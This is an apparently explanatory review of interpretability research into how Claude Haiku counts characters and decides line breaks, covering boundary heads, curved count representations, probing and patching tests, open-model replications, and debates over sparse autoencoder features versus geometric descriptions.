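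Haiku's three heads divide up the range less neatly. The output of the first varies most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. The second varies most between 10 and 20, and the third between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs follows a curve in two dimensions on which the values are evenly spaced. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that others must exist to supply the curvature, and then found them. This prediction is better evidence for their account than an explanation devised after they had seen all the heads.

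### Deciding whether the word fits

The boundary heads supply the number of characters remaining, which the model must then compare with the length of the next word. To study this comparison, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. Both sets of averages are only moderately curved, and they lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

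If one ignores the remaining curvature, the calculation is short. Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The model represents $r$ characters remaining as $rp$ and a next word that needs $\ell$ characters as $\ell q$. The residual stream contains their sum, $x = rp + \ell q$, and its inner product with $q - p$ is

$$(q-p)^T x = \ell - r$$

The word is too long if this number is positive. The points where it equals zero form a plane that separates the words that are too long from the words that fit. A word that exactly fills the line lies on the plane and still fits. In the aluminum example, $r$ is 8 and $\ell$ is 10, so the result is 2 and a newline is correct. "Tin" would need 5 characters with its space and period, so the result would be −3 and the word would fit.

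The paper states that a line break is needed when the number of characters remaining minus the word length is at least zero. By the paper's definitions, the word fits when this is true, so the inequality appears to be reversed. This doesn't affect the geometry, because the same plane separates words that fit from words that don't.

The two quantities need different directions because if the model wrote both along the same one, it would retain only their sum, $r + \ell$. Eight characters remaining with ten needed would then look the same as ten remaining with eight needed, although only the first case calls for a newline. The directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular, but if they were close together, a little noise could push a point across the plane.

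With this arrangement, a single feature can compute the decision in one step. The feature receives a positive contribution from the word's length and a negative one from the space remaining, and it becomes active when the total crosses a threshold. The parallelogram constraint, which ruled out a one-step detector for sums equal to 5 in the addition example, allows a one-step test of whether one number exceeds another.

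Gurnee and colleagues then applied the plane they derived from the averages to real data and got an AUC of 0.91. This means that 91% of the time, a random position where a newline is correct scores higher than a random position where it isn't. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions, and others from Haiku mispredicting the next word. The researchers calculated the averages using the length of the true next token, as if Haiku always predicted it correctly.

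The AUC measures how well the plane predicts the correct answer, but Haiku may not use a single plane to decide. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes a similar comparison, choosing the larger of two numbers, in two steps. The model represents the numbers along two nearly perpendicular directions, and a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. But most of the neurons in the first step only compare numbers within limited ranges, or detect that the numbers are in such a range. Neurons in the next layer combine these results into an overall answer. Haiku's break predictors come in families, so they might divide up the comparison in a similar way.

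### Counting characters with attention

Counting was the most complicated mechanism in the study. It begins with the token embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. When the researchers averaged the embeddings for each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rippled circle. The first three principal components captured 70% of the variance in these averages.

To get a character count, the model has to add up the lengths of all the tokens on the line, but an attention head computes a weighted average. Its weights always add up to one, so if it spread them evenly over the line, it would get the same result for four five-character tokens as for eight of them.

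The previous newline offers a way around this, because it can absorb the attention that the head doesn't need. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy head that gives each token after the newline a fixed weight $\alpha$. After $j$ tokens, the newline still has a weight of $1 - \alpha j$. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and a token with $\ell_t$ characters contributes $\ell_t$ times a fixed vector $v$. The output is

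$$\sum_{t=1}^{j} \alpha\,\ell_t\,v = \alpha c\,v$$

so its length is proportional to the character count. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the line so far has tokens of 4, 6, 2 and 5 characters. The newline keeps 80% of the attention, and the length of the output is 0.05 × 17 = 0.85. After 20 tokens the newline has no attention left to give up, and this method stops working.

Haiku's heads are less precise and rely heavily on the average token length, about four characters. Each head attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens after it, then spreads its attention over a limited window of recent tokens, so the attention left on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. The head converts this into an estimated character count and corrects it if the tokens are unusually short or long.

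The researchers describe one layer 0 head in detail. It attends to the newline for about four tokens, and its window then covers the previous four to eight:

| Where the head attends | Counts it promotes | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
| Only to other tokens | About 40 | |
| Correction if those tokens are short (under 4 characters) | 10 to 35 | Above 40 |
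| Correction if those tokens are long (5 or more) | Above 40 | 10 to 35 |

These ranges match simple estimates. Four tokens of four characters each make 16 characters, which is within the first range. By the time the head stops attending to the newline, the line has at least 8 to 12 tokens, or 32 to 48 characters. When the head divides its attention between the newline and other tokens, its output mixes the two estimates.

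Each head therefore makes only a rough classification, but the heads shift their attention away from the newline after different numbers of tokens, so together they cover more of the line. To get a combined estimate, the researchers added up the heads' outputs and took the count whose probe responded most strongly. This estimate explained 93% of the variance in the true count ($R^2 = 0.93$) with the five most important heads in layer 0, and 97% with eleven heads from the first two layers. The layer 1 heads also use token lengths, but they can start from layer 0's estimate.

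Even 0.97 leaves errors that matter for line breaking. The 150 count probes trained on activations after layer 1 have a root mean square error of five characters, and in the aluminum example the word is too long by only two characters. The error at a count of 42 is probably smaller than average, because the representation is more precise at low counts. Still, the first two layers alone may not give Haiku enough precision for a close decision, though later layers sharpen the representation further.

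Other models may not count in the same layers. T-Tech trained linear probes for the count in seven open models, and the best layer was never one of the first two. It was layer 3 in Pythia-160m, layer 5 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in Gemma-2-9B. T-Tech didn't examine individual attention heads, so those models could still use the same algorithm. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (Hickok, Al Dalahmah and colleagues, 2026) also studies the shape of the count representation in open models, but with a method for finding the shape's edges rather than the heads that produce it.

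### Why can't one head create the curve?

The layer 0 head described above mixes two main estimates. Let $n$ be the vector it writes when it attends only to the newline, and $f$ the vector it writes when it attends only to other tokens of average length. If the newline has an attention weight of $A$, the output is approximately

$$A\,n + (1-A)\,f$$

As the line gets longer, the attention weight $A$ falls from 1 to 0 and the output moves from $n$ to $f$ along a straight path. How quickly $A$ changes affects how fast the output moves but not its path. The OV matrix can turn or stretch the path but can't bend it.

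A second head can add a bend. Suppose one head's output moves one unit to the right between the 4th and 12th tokens, and another's moves one unit up between the 12th and 20th. Their sum goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). If the ranges overlap, the corner becomes rounder. Haiku builds its count curve this way. Each important head in layer 0 writes almost along a ray, and the curve appears only in their sum. In layer 1, a single head's output can be curved because its inputs from layer 0 are already curved.

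This limit depends on a head's inputs, because a head whose attention moved between three very different tokens could produce a curved output on its own. Gurnee and colleagues make the narrower claim that the curvature already present in a head's inputs constrains its output. In layer 0, these heads respond mainly to the difference between the newline and ordinary tokens.

*Gating Enables Curvature* (2026) reports that, in its statistical model of attention, standard attention layers can produce only intrinsically flat geometry, and adding a multiplicative gate allows curved geometry. But intrinsic curvature differs from the bending of the count curve. A bent wire is intrinsically flat, because bending it doesn't change distances along it. The result therefore doesn't settle how far a single head could bend a curve.

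### What remains unexplained

Haiku seems to measure the length of each completed line with a similar counting algorithm. Some of the heads are different, probably because the usual method has to change when the current token is itself a newline. How Haiku combines the lengths of several lines into one line width is still unknown, and the possible methods can give different answers. For the first four lines of the Gettysburg Address example, the longest line gives the correct width of 40, but an average that weights each line half as much as the next gives only 37.7. Lines usually end before the limit, so a model using such an average would have to correct it upwards or break some lines too early.

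The account also doesn't explain how Haiku gets from its prediction of "aluminum" to the number of characters the word needs. The late activations contain the length of the next token, but a word may have several tokens or punctuation attached. Gurnee and colleagues think the separating plane is clearly part of the mechanism, but that the mechanism must include something more for outputs of several tokens.

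The researchers didn't study how the model deals with uncertainty about its own count, how it adapts when the line width changes partway through a document, or how it handles formats with special rules, such as footnotes in LaTeX and links in Markdown. The MLP layers may also contribute to the count. The researchers left them out because their effect on the count representation is a quarter of the attention heads'.

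## How were the geometric claims tested?

Gurnee and colleagues based their account partly on probes, which can predict a quantity accurately and still give a wrong impression of how a model represents it. A linear regression they fitted to Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but they warn that this doesn't mean Haiku stores the count along a straight line.

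A half circle shows how a straight-line probe can succeed on a curve. Suppose that points lie at equal distances along it, at angles $\varphi$ from −90 to 90 degrees, with the coordinates $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. The best linear probe ignores the cosine and predicts the angle from the sine, which rises all the way from one end to the other. With angles in radians, its accuracy is

$$R^2 = \frac{(\text{mean of } \varphi\sin\varphi)^2}{(\text{mean of } \varphi^2)\,(\text{mean of } \sin^2\varphi)} = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{(\pi^2/12)(1/2)} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

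This is almost exactly the figure for Haiku, although nobody would call a half circle straight.

Errors can also be sizeable when $R^2$ is high. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of about 43 characters, so an $R^2$ of 0.985 would leave a typical error of $43 \times \sqrt{0.015}$, or about five characters. The 150 separate count probes, which don't assume a straight line, have a similar error. Gurnee and colleagues attribute an error of this size to noise in the representation itself.

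Neither kind of probe can show whether Haiku uses the information, so the researchers also changed its activations.

### Removing the count

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the count from the residual stream at one early layer by zeroing the components along the top principal directions of the 150 average activations. For comparison, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. They then measured how much worse Haiku predicted newlines and all other tokens. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline.

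The difference between newlines and other tokens is more convincing than the comparison with a random subspace. A few random directions contain very little of what is in a large residual stream, so removing them would rarely do much harm. But if the count subspace also carried a lot of general information about the text, removing it should have made Haiku worse at predicting ordinary words too.

The researchers caution that other features may share a subspace through superposition, so removing the subspace may also remove part of those features. They consider this less likely here because the count subspace is active on most tokens and is therefore a poor place to store anything else. Still, the experiment wouldn't reveal a second feature in the same subspace that also matters mainly for newlines.

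### Replacing one count with another

Removing the count shows that line breaking depends on the subspace, but not that positions within it stand for particular counts. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku a false count at the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation over all tokens in their dataset with a count of $c$. They changed the original activation $a$ to

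$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

This removes what is typical of tokens with a count of 42 and adds what is typical of tokens with a count of $c$. Everything else about the activation stays the same, including the information that the current word is "called". The researchers also tried a version limited to the six-dimensional count subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, this version amounts to

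$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + P(\mu_c - \mu_{42})$$

They made the change in three adjacent early layers, on the last two words of the prompt, "also" and "called", because the attribution graph had count features on both. To keep the two words consistent, they always set the count for "also" six characters lower than the count for "called".

If the account is right, Haiku should predict a newline only for counts above 40, the highest count at which "aluminum" and its period still fit. The researchers tried a range of counts and found that changing the six dimensions was enough to change Haiku's line breaking, despite any evidence of the true count left in the rest of the residual stream.

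The researchers repeated both experiments for characters remaining, which Haiku represents in two dimensions. Removing these dimensions again had a large effect only when the next token was a newline. Replacing the average for the true number, eight, with the averages for other numbers raised or lowered the probability of a newline. Together, the two sets of experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses both the character count and the characters remaining, but they don't show that the count affects the output through the characters remaining. The evidence for that link comes from the attribution graph and the boundary heads.

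### Can a patch create its own effect?

Patching part of an activation can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion, which can occur in subspaces of any dimension. Suppose an activation has two relevant coordinates:

- The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but later layers ignore it.
- The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would respond if it changed.

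Patching the diagonal direction between these coordinates with its value from prompt B moves the activation for prompt A from (1, 0) to (0, −1). This gives the second coordinate a value that neither prompt produces. The output changes, and a researcher may mistake this for evidence that the model stores the difference between the prompts along the diagonal.

The count experiments are partly protected against this because Gurnee and colleagues derived their subspace from the differences between average activations. If the averages don't differ along some direction, that direction is perpendicular to all the principal components, so the patch can't change the activation along it.

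The risk is greater when researchers train a subspace to have as large an effect as possible, which Gurnee and colleagues didn't do. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested such trained subspaces on three grammatical tasks in four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, between 58% and 71% of the subspaces' total effect went beyond the effect of replacing the entire activation, even in the most favourable context. When replacing part of an activation has a larger effect than replacing all of it, the intervention probably isn't reproducing the model's normal mechanism.

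Their patches leave the curve itself largely untested, because each one jumps from one point on it to another. The result would be much the same if Haiku had 150 separate states that happened to lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which the activation is moved gradually and the output is measured along the way. The study fits one manifold to a model's activations and another to its output probabilities. Moving the activation along its manifold changed the outputs much as they change naturally, while moving it in a straight line took it through regions that the model doesn't normally use and made the outputs unnatural. The language tasks involved cyclic and sequential concepts and more complex graphs, but the same comparison would be informative for character counts.

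### A visual illusion for a language model

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to predict a mistake. Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads on other kinds of text and found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to `@@` instead. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, `@@` marks the start and end of information about a change's position. A line of code can follow the closing `@@`, so it makes sense for the model to start counting there rather than at the newline.

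The researchers then inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads split their attention between the newline and `@@`, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted a newline, to which it had assigned a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

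To check whether any meaningless insertion would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions, half of them the same character twice. Most pairs had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. Only a few, including `>>`, `}}`, `||` and `;|`, disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these look like code or delimiters. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to have a larger effect on the prediction.

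This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Code-like characters could also lower Haiku's probability of a newline by making the text look less like wrapped prose. Holding the heads' attention at its original pattern while leaving `@@` in the text would help separate the two explanations.

The illusion also appeared when Haiku was explicitly asked to compare the lengths of two texts, regardless of the order of the options. When the part of one text after `@@` was longer than the whole of the other text, Haiku correctly chose the other text as the shorter one. This is expected if the model measures length from `@@` onwards, and is harder to explain as general confusion.

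### A head with three jobs

The illusion was possible because the heads have other uses outside wrapped prose. Luger and colleagues later examined one of the line-width heads across a much wider range of text and found that it does three things:

- On a newline, it attends to a previous newline. This helps it measure the width of the line, using information from counting heads in the layer before.
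- In years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits in two, it attends from the second part to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- In long words that the tokenizer splits, it often attends from a later part to an earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

To check that these behaviours also differ inside the head, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs that gave the largest output. They applied PCA separately to the head's queries, keys and outputs, and each time the three behaviours formed separate clusters. They treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, because a difference that stands out in a plot may have no effect on attention. A more direct test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. They haven't done this yet, but they were able to assign nearly all the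 examples they looked at to one of the three behaviours.

These findings are consistent with the line-breaking study, which described the head correctly for the text it used. But they limit what an experiment on the whole head could show, because disabling the head would also affect how the model processes years and long words. Replacing the count within a subspace avoids this problem.

Even a description of a single function of an attention head can be incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed this limit. The line-breaking experiments used prose with line widths of 15 to 150 characters, and the heads studied there may have similar unknown limits outside that range.

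### The search for the curve in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku, because its weights aren't public. In February 2026, T-Tech looked for the same representation in seven open models. At the layer where a linear probe worked best, it measured how well the probe predicted the character count and how much of the variation in the average activations lay in three dimensions. All the text had a width of 150 characters, so the counts were spread almost evenly, and each $R^2$ corresponds to an approximate error:

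| Model | $R^2$ | Approximate error (characters) | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

In the models with accurate probes, the averages form a smooth curve in order of the count, as they do in Haiku. But the probes are still much less accurate than Haiku's, and three dimensions usually capture about as much of the variance as six do in Haiku. The two differences may be related, since a curve with fewer bends has less room to keep neighbouring counts apart. However, the numbers aren't strictly comparable, because T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used 28.

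The two Pythia models are further evidence that a probe reveals little about how a model uses the count. Probes can read the count about equally easily from both, but the larger model predicted newlines correctly 64% of the time and the smaller one only 36%.

T-Tech also measured how the curve turns in its first two dimensions. In Llama, it turned in the same direction at 99.2% of steps from one count to the next, compared with 57.7% in GPT-2, where random turning would give 50%. The curves in Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B would complete a full turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the chosen text width and probably results from it. PCA can produce wave-shaped components from any smoothly varying data, so a single turn is not evidence that the model uses a counter that repeats every 155 characters.

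Todd and colleagues found evidence for this interpretation when they fitted an ideal helix with the same period to Llama's activations. The helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300, because the curve didn't make a second turn in those three dimensions.

T-Tech describes the probing in its report as correlational. The report is useful evidence that similar curves are common, but it can't show that any of these models use them. *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), an earlier draft by one of the two people who wrote the report, has placeholder text instead of findings, so it adds no independent support.

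Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the curve by removing the top three principal directions of the average activations at layer 5. For lines 150 characters wide, the average error in the position of the line break rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, and the effect was larger for wider lines. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. This experiment, run by a different group, is the closest replication of an intervention on Haiku.

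They also built a second three-dimensional subspace from probes trained to predict the count, its sine and its cosine. The activations followed a helix in this subspace too, but removing it had little effect at widths up to 150. A subspace can therefore contain a clear helix without being the one the model depends on.

The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to bring Llama's activations closer to an ideal helix in the probe subspace, without ever rewarding correct newlines. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training directly on the correct next tokens reduced it to 4.6. Todd and colleagues regard the improvement as support for the earlier account of line breaking, but their own comparisons weaken that conclusion:

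| Change to the model | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5 |
| Training towards a helix | 7.3 |
| Training towards an evenly spaced straight line | 8.4 |
| Training towards a helix in a random subspace | 10.6 |
| Original model with only the improved helix patched in | 12.9 |

A straight line was almost as good a target as a helix, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the curved shape. Patching the improved helix into the original model barely helped, which means training must also have changed something outside the three dimensions it targeted. The researchers had to patch 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions to recover about two thirds of the improvement at layer 5. The removal experiment is better evidence that Llama uses a compact representation of the count.

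The most detailed match with the boundary heads comes from a different task. Dunefsky and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given final word. They found three heads in layer 18 that respond more strongly as the sentence approaches its target length. Each head's output peaks at a different stage, much like the outputs of Haiku's sets of boundary heads.

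The researchers then studied the same heads on random strings of 5 to 49 characters, where the model has to infer the target length from earlier strings. The heads' keys carry the target length, their queries carry the current position, and the two lie on similar curves. In two of the heads, a query is most similar to the key for the matching length. In the third, the closest match is slightly offset. The similarities also show ringing.

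These results suggest that other models also compare two curves, and that they do so in tasks other than line breaking. The causal evidence is less specific than the geometric evidence, because Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the activations at the ends of the earlier strings, not just their positions on the curve. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, so they knew which pattern to look for.

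## Which parts of the geometry does a graph leave out?

The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt contains the variables that Haiku uses to break the line, but it doesn't show that the model represents them along curves. Some of the missing information is in the weights of the model or the crosscoder. The rest isn't in the weights, and recovering it requires running the model on more text.

| Part of the geometry | What the graph shows | Where the rest is |
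|---|---|---|
| Full range of counts | Count features active on this prompt | Absent: requires many texts with known counts |
| Order of the features and angles between them | Separate nodes | In the crosscoder's decoder vectors |
| Contribution of each attention head | One edge for all heads together | In the OV weights and the recorded attention patterns |
| Comparison of count with width | Nothing, because attention is frozen | In the QK weights |
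| Stretches of the curve that the features reconstruct badly | Error nodes | Absent: requires the model's own activations |

Only two count features are active on "called", so the graph covers a short stretch of the curve. The crosscoder's weights include decoder vectors for the other eight, but they don't show which counts, such as 10 or 140, those features represent. Gurnee and colleagues could match features to counts only by measuring each feature's average activity on the synthetic text.

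The angles are easier to obtain. Once a researcher has the ten features, the cosine similarities between their decoders show which ones are neighbours, and therefore their order. The researcher still needs some text to tell which end of the sequence is the start of the line.

A researcher can also split an edge into the contributions of individual heads. This matters for counting because the important heads in layer 0 each write almost along a ray, and only their sum traces the curve. But each head's contribution is still a single number, so it doesn't show the direction in which the head writes.

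### One rotation or 64 weights

The comparison of count with width is a good example of information that is present in the weights but hard to recognise. Suppose a model represents both quantities on the same circle, and a dictionary has eight features for each, spaced 45 degrees apart. The decoder vector of feature $k$ is

$$d_k = (\cos 45°k,\ \sin 45°k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7$$

A boundary head rotates the count by 45 degrees before comparing it with the width. Its whole mechanism is a 2-by-2 matrix:

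$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

In terms of features, the same head has a weight for every pair of a count feature $k$ and a width feature $j$:

$$w_{jk} = d_j^T R\, d_k = \cos(45°(j-k-1))$$

Of the resulting 64 weights, eight are 1, sixteen are 0.71, sixteen are 0, sixteen are −0.71 and eight are −1. Someone who sees them as an unordered list has no reason to suspect a rotation. But the pattern is easy to see when the features in the table are in order, because each value then fills diagonals.

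A single prompt reveals only a few of these weights. Let the count lie at 67.5 degrees, halfway between the features at 45 and 90 degrees, and let the width lie at 112.5 degrees, halfway between those at 90 and 135. Two features are then active on each side, all with a strength of 0.54, and a QK attribution has four terms:

| | Width feature at 90° | Width feature at 135° |
|---|---|---|
| Count feature at 45° | 0.29 | 0.21 |
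| Count feature at 90° | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The terms add up to 1, the highest possible score, so the attribution correctly explains why the head attends to the newline here. The other 60 weights don't appear in it. The four terms would look the same if the head had learned this one combination and did something else at all other widths.

The full set of weights does contain the rotation. If $D$ is the matrix with the eight decoder vectors as its rows, the weights form the matrix $W = D R D^T$, and a researcher can recover the rotation as

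$$R = \tfrac{1}{16} D^T W D$$

This calculation only works for someone who has already picked out the right sixteen features from the dictionary.

The reduction is smaller for Haiku's real curve. If line width had ten features, as character count does, each boundary head would have 100 pair weights, whereas a general matrix on a six-dimensional subspace has 36 entries, which is still a lot to interpret. The larger reduction comes from recognising that the matrix approximately slides the curve along itself, so one number, the offset in characters, describes most of what it does.

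### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues call the relationship between the two descriptions feature-manifold duality. Apart from reconstruction error, the activities of the count features describe the representation completely, and so does a position on the curve. Likewise, the pair weights and the rotation both describe the same attention head. The researchers expect that geometric structures in models can commonly be described by a single overall coordinate and also approximated by local pieces.

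The two descriptions can be equally true, but one may be easier to understand. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra complexity of an explanation that stops at the features when further structure would allow a simpler one. They still consider it a considerable achievement for an automated method to find any true and understandable description of a model's computation, and they see the tax as a reason to keep simplifying afterwards.

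The researchers' own study found geometric descriptions only for the steps that involve numbers. It relied entirely on features for steps that depend on meaning, such as the prediction of "aluminum". Besides curves, the researchers mention hierarchies of features and large-scale patterns in a model's weights as other possible ways to simplify the description.

### Are directions the wrong unit?

Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that interpretability should treat geometric objects, rather than directions, as its basic units. They trace several known problems with SAEs to studying one feature at a time.

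One of these problems is that steering a model with a single feature often works badly. The circle example above shows why. Suppose a researcher tries to raise the count by adding 1 to the strength of the feature at 90 degrees. The activation turns by only 11 degrees, but its length almost doubles, so most of the intervention pushes the activation off the circle rather than along it.

Feature labels can also leave out geometry. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes two features in Llama-3.1-8B, one labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other with a label about the effects of extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither indicates that the features lie at opposite ends of one temperature scale.

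*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a different objection. Hewitt trained a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, that steered for four different tasks at four different strengths. If each direction stood for one concept, a longer vector should only give more of that concept. Two other vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one.

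Hewitt's training searched for vectors with these effects, so they may not be directions that the model normally uses. The result doesn't favour curves either. Hewitt advises expecting that a network may respond to any intervention in a complicated way, and relying on strong evaluations instead of a theory of how it represents concepts.

The line-breaking study is the best argument for keeping features. Gurnee and colleagues tried to do without them and failed, and the overlapping count features then led them to the curve. The geometric method also requires a variable that someone can name and measure. Anyone can count the characters in a line, so the researchers could average the activations at each count. "Unfamiliar name" and most of the other features in Haiku's graphs have no comparable scale. Even with a known variable, the analysis took researchers a lot of time.

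Bhalla and colleagues depend on named variables and features too. They found their first set of manifolds by writing templates that vary a known quantity, such as an age or a temperature. Their search for unknown manifolds starts from SAE features. Their criticism therefore applies much more to interpreting features one by one than to using features at all.

### When do sparse features capture a curve?

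An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately has to preserve the shape of a curve somehow. What varies is how it divides the shape among its features. Bhalla and colleagues consider the ideal case to be a small, fixed group of features $S^*$ that can rebuild every point $x$ on the manifold:

$$\left\| x - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x)\, D_i \right\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $D_i$ is its decoder vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept. The group may not have more features than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. They distinguish three regimes:

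- Compact capture is this ideal case. The same few features are active everywhere on the manifold and work like a set of coordinates.
- Shattering means that each feature covers its own small region, so features from different regions are almost never active together.
- Dilution lies between the two. The features cover overlapping regions of various sizes, many of them are redundant, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

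The paper proves that compact capture is possible if a suitable group of features exists, the reconstruction is accurate, and no two decoder vectors in the dictionary are too similar. The limit on their cosine similarity is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that fills six dimensions. The proof also assumes an idealised way of choosing the active features, which a trained encoder may not match.

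To see which regime occurs in practice, the researchers first made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, adding several together at each data point. They then varied how many features the SAE could use at once. The shapes shattered when it could use very few, capture was best at around four, and larger numbers led to dilution.

The SAEs that the researchers trained on Llama-3.1-8B were in the dilution regime. When the researchers picked features for a manifold one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. Each SAE explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, so high overall accuracy evidently doesn't ensure that an SAE divides a manifold tidily among its features.

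Haiku's character count doesn't meet the standard for compact capture either, since Haiku uses ten features to represent a count that spans six dimensions. Still, a researcher can read ten features with smooth, overlapping ranges as a sequence. A more redundant set would have made the curve harder to notice.

The concern of Michaud and colleagues that bigger dictionaries may mostly divide common curves more finely comes from treating the training of an SAE as a budgeting problem. Let $p_i$ be how often property $i$ of the text occurs, and let $n_i$ be the number of SAE features that describe it. The SAE has $N$ features in total and tries to minimise

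$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that property. An ordinary feature needs one unit of the budget, after which $L_i$ stops falling. On a curve, $L_i$ may keep falling slowly as the features get narrower.

Suppose that every property is a curve with $L_i = n_i^{-\beta}$, and that the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best allocation, an extra feature reduces the loss equally wherever the SAE puts it, which gives

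$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common curves take up most of the dictionary, and the number of different properties it represents grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, an SAE with ten times as many features represents only 6.3 times as many properties. An attribution graph would then have more nodes for the same common variable, and error nodes in place of rare variables.

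It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One symptom would be many nearly parallel decoder vectors. Michaud and colleagues compared SAEs for language and vision models on this measure and found some differences. The one curve examined in Haiku is reassuring, because larger crosscoders didn't divide it more finely.

### Clustering features that are active together

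Software might be able to reassemble a curve that is spread over many features. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping features with similar decoder vectors, but similarity can fail to show which features belong together, even for a simple circle. In the eight-feature example, features 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0, the same as two unrelated features, and features on opposite sides have a similarity of −1.

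Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active instead. Their method uses an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability $p(s)$ that satisfies

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$, controlling for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other.

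The method looks for groups of features with strong links, whether positive or negative. Negative links are useful because two features may rarely be active together precisely because they belong to the same scale, as with one for freezing weather and one for extreme heat. The method then projects the activations onto the subspace spanned by each group's decoder vectors, where the shape should become visible.

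To compare ways of measuring these links, the researchers took three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The Ising model and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three groups more clearly than decoder similarity or the correlation between activation strengths. The test used only nine features, which the researchers had chosen for their connection to known manifolds.

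When applied to a whole SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a manifold that the researchers hadn't known about, which represents the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific texts. Nobody had to name these variables in advance, so this is the kind of discovery that the line-breaking study called for.

However, the groups can only be as good as the features, and many features respond to several things, which blurs the pattern of activity. Bhalla and colleagues call their approach "a workaround, not a solution". Goodfire adds that after finding a shape, researchers still have to explain how the model computes with it. For line breaking, this required studying individual attention heads.

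### Learning subspaces instead of directions

Another remedy is to change what the dictionary learns. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a network that resembles an SAE but divides its features into blocks. Each block spans a subspace of several dimensions. In the simplest version, the encoder calculates a short list of coordinates $z_b$ for every block $b$, keeps the $k$ blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is

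$$\hat{x} = \sum_{b\, \in\, \text{top } k} z_b D_b$$

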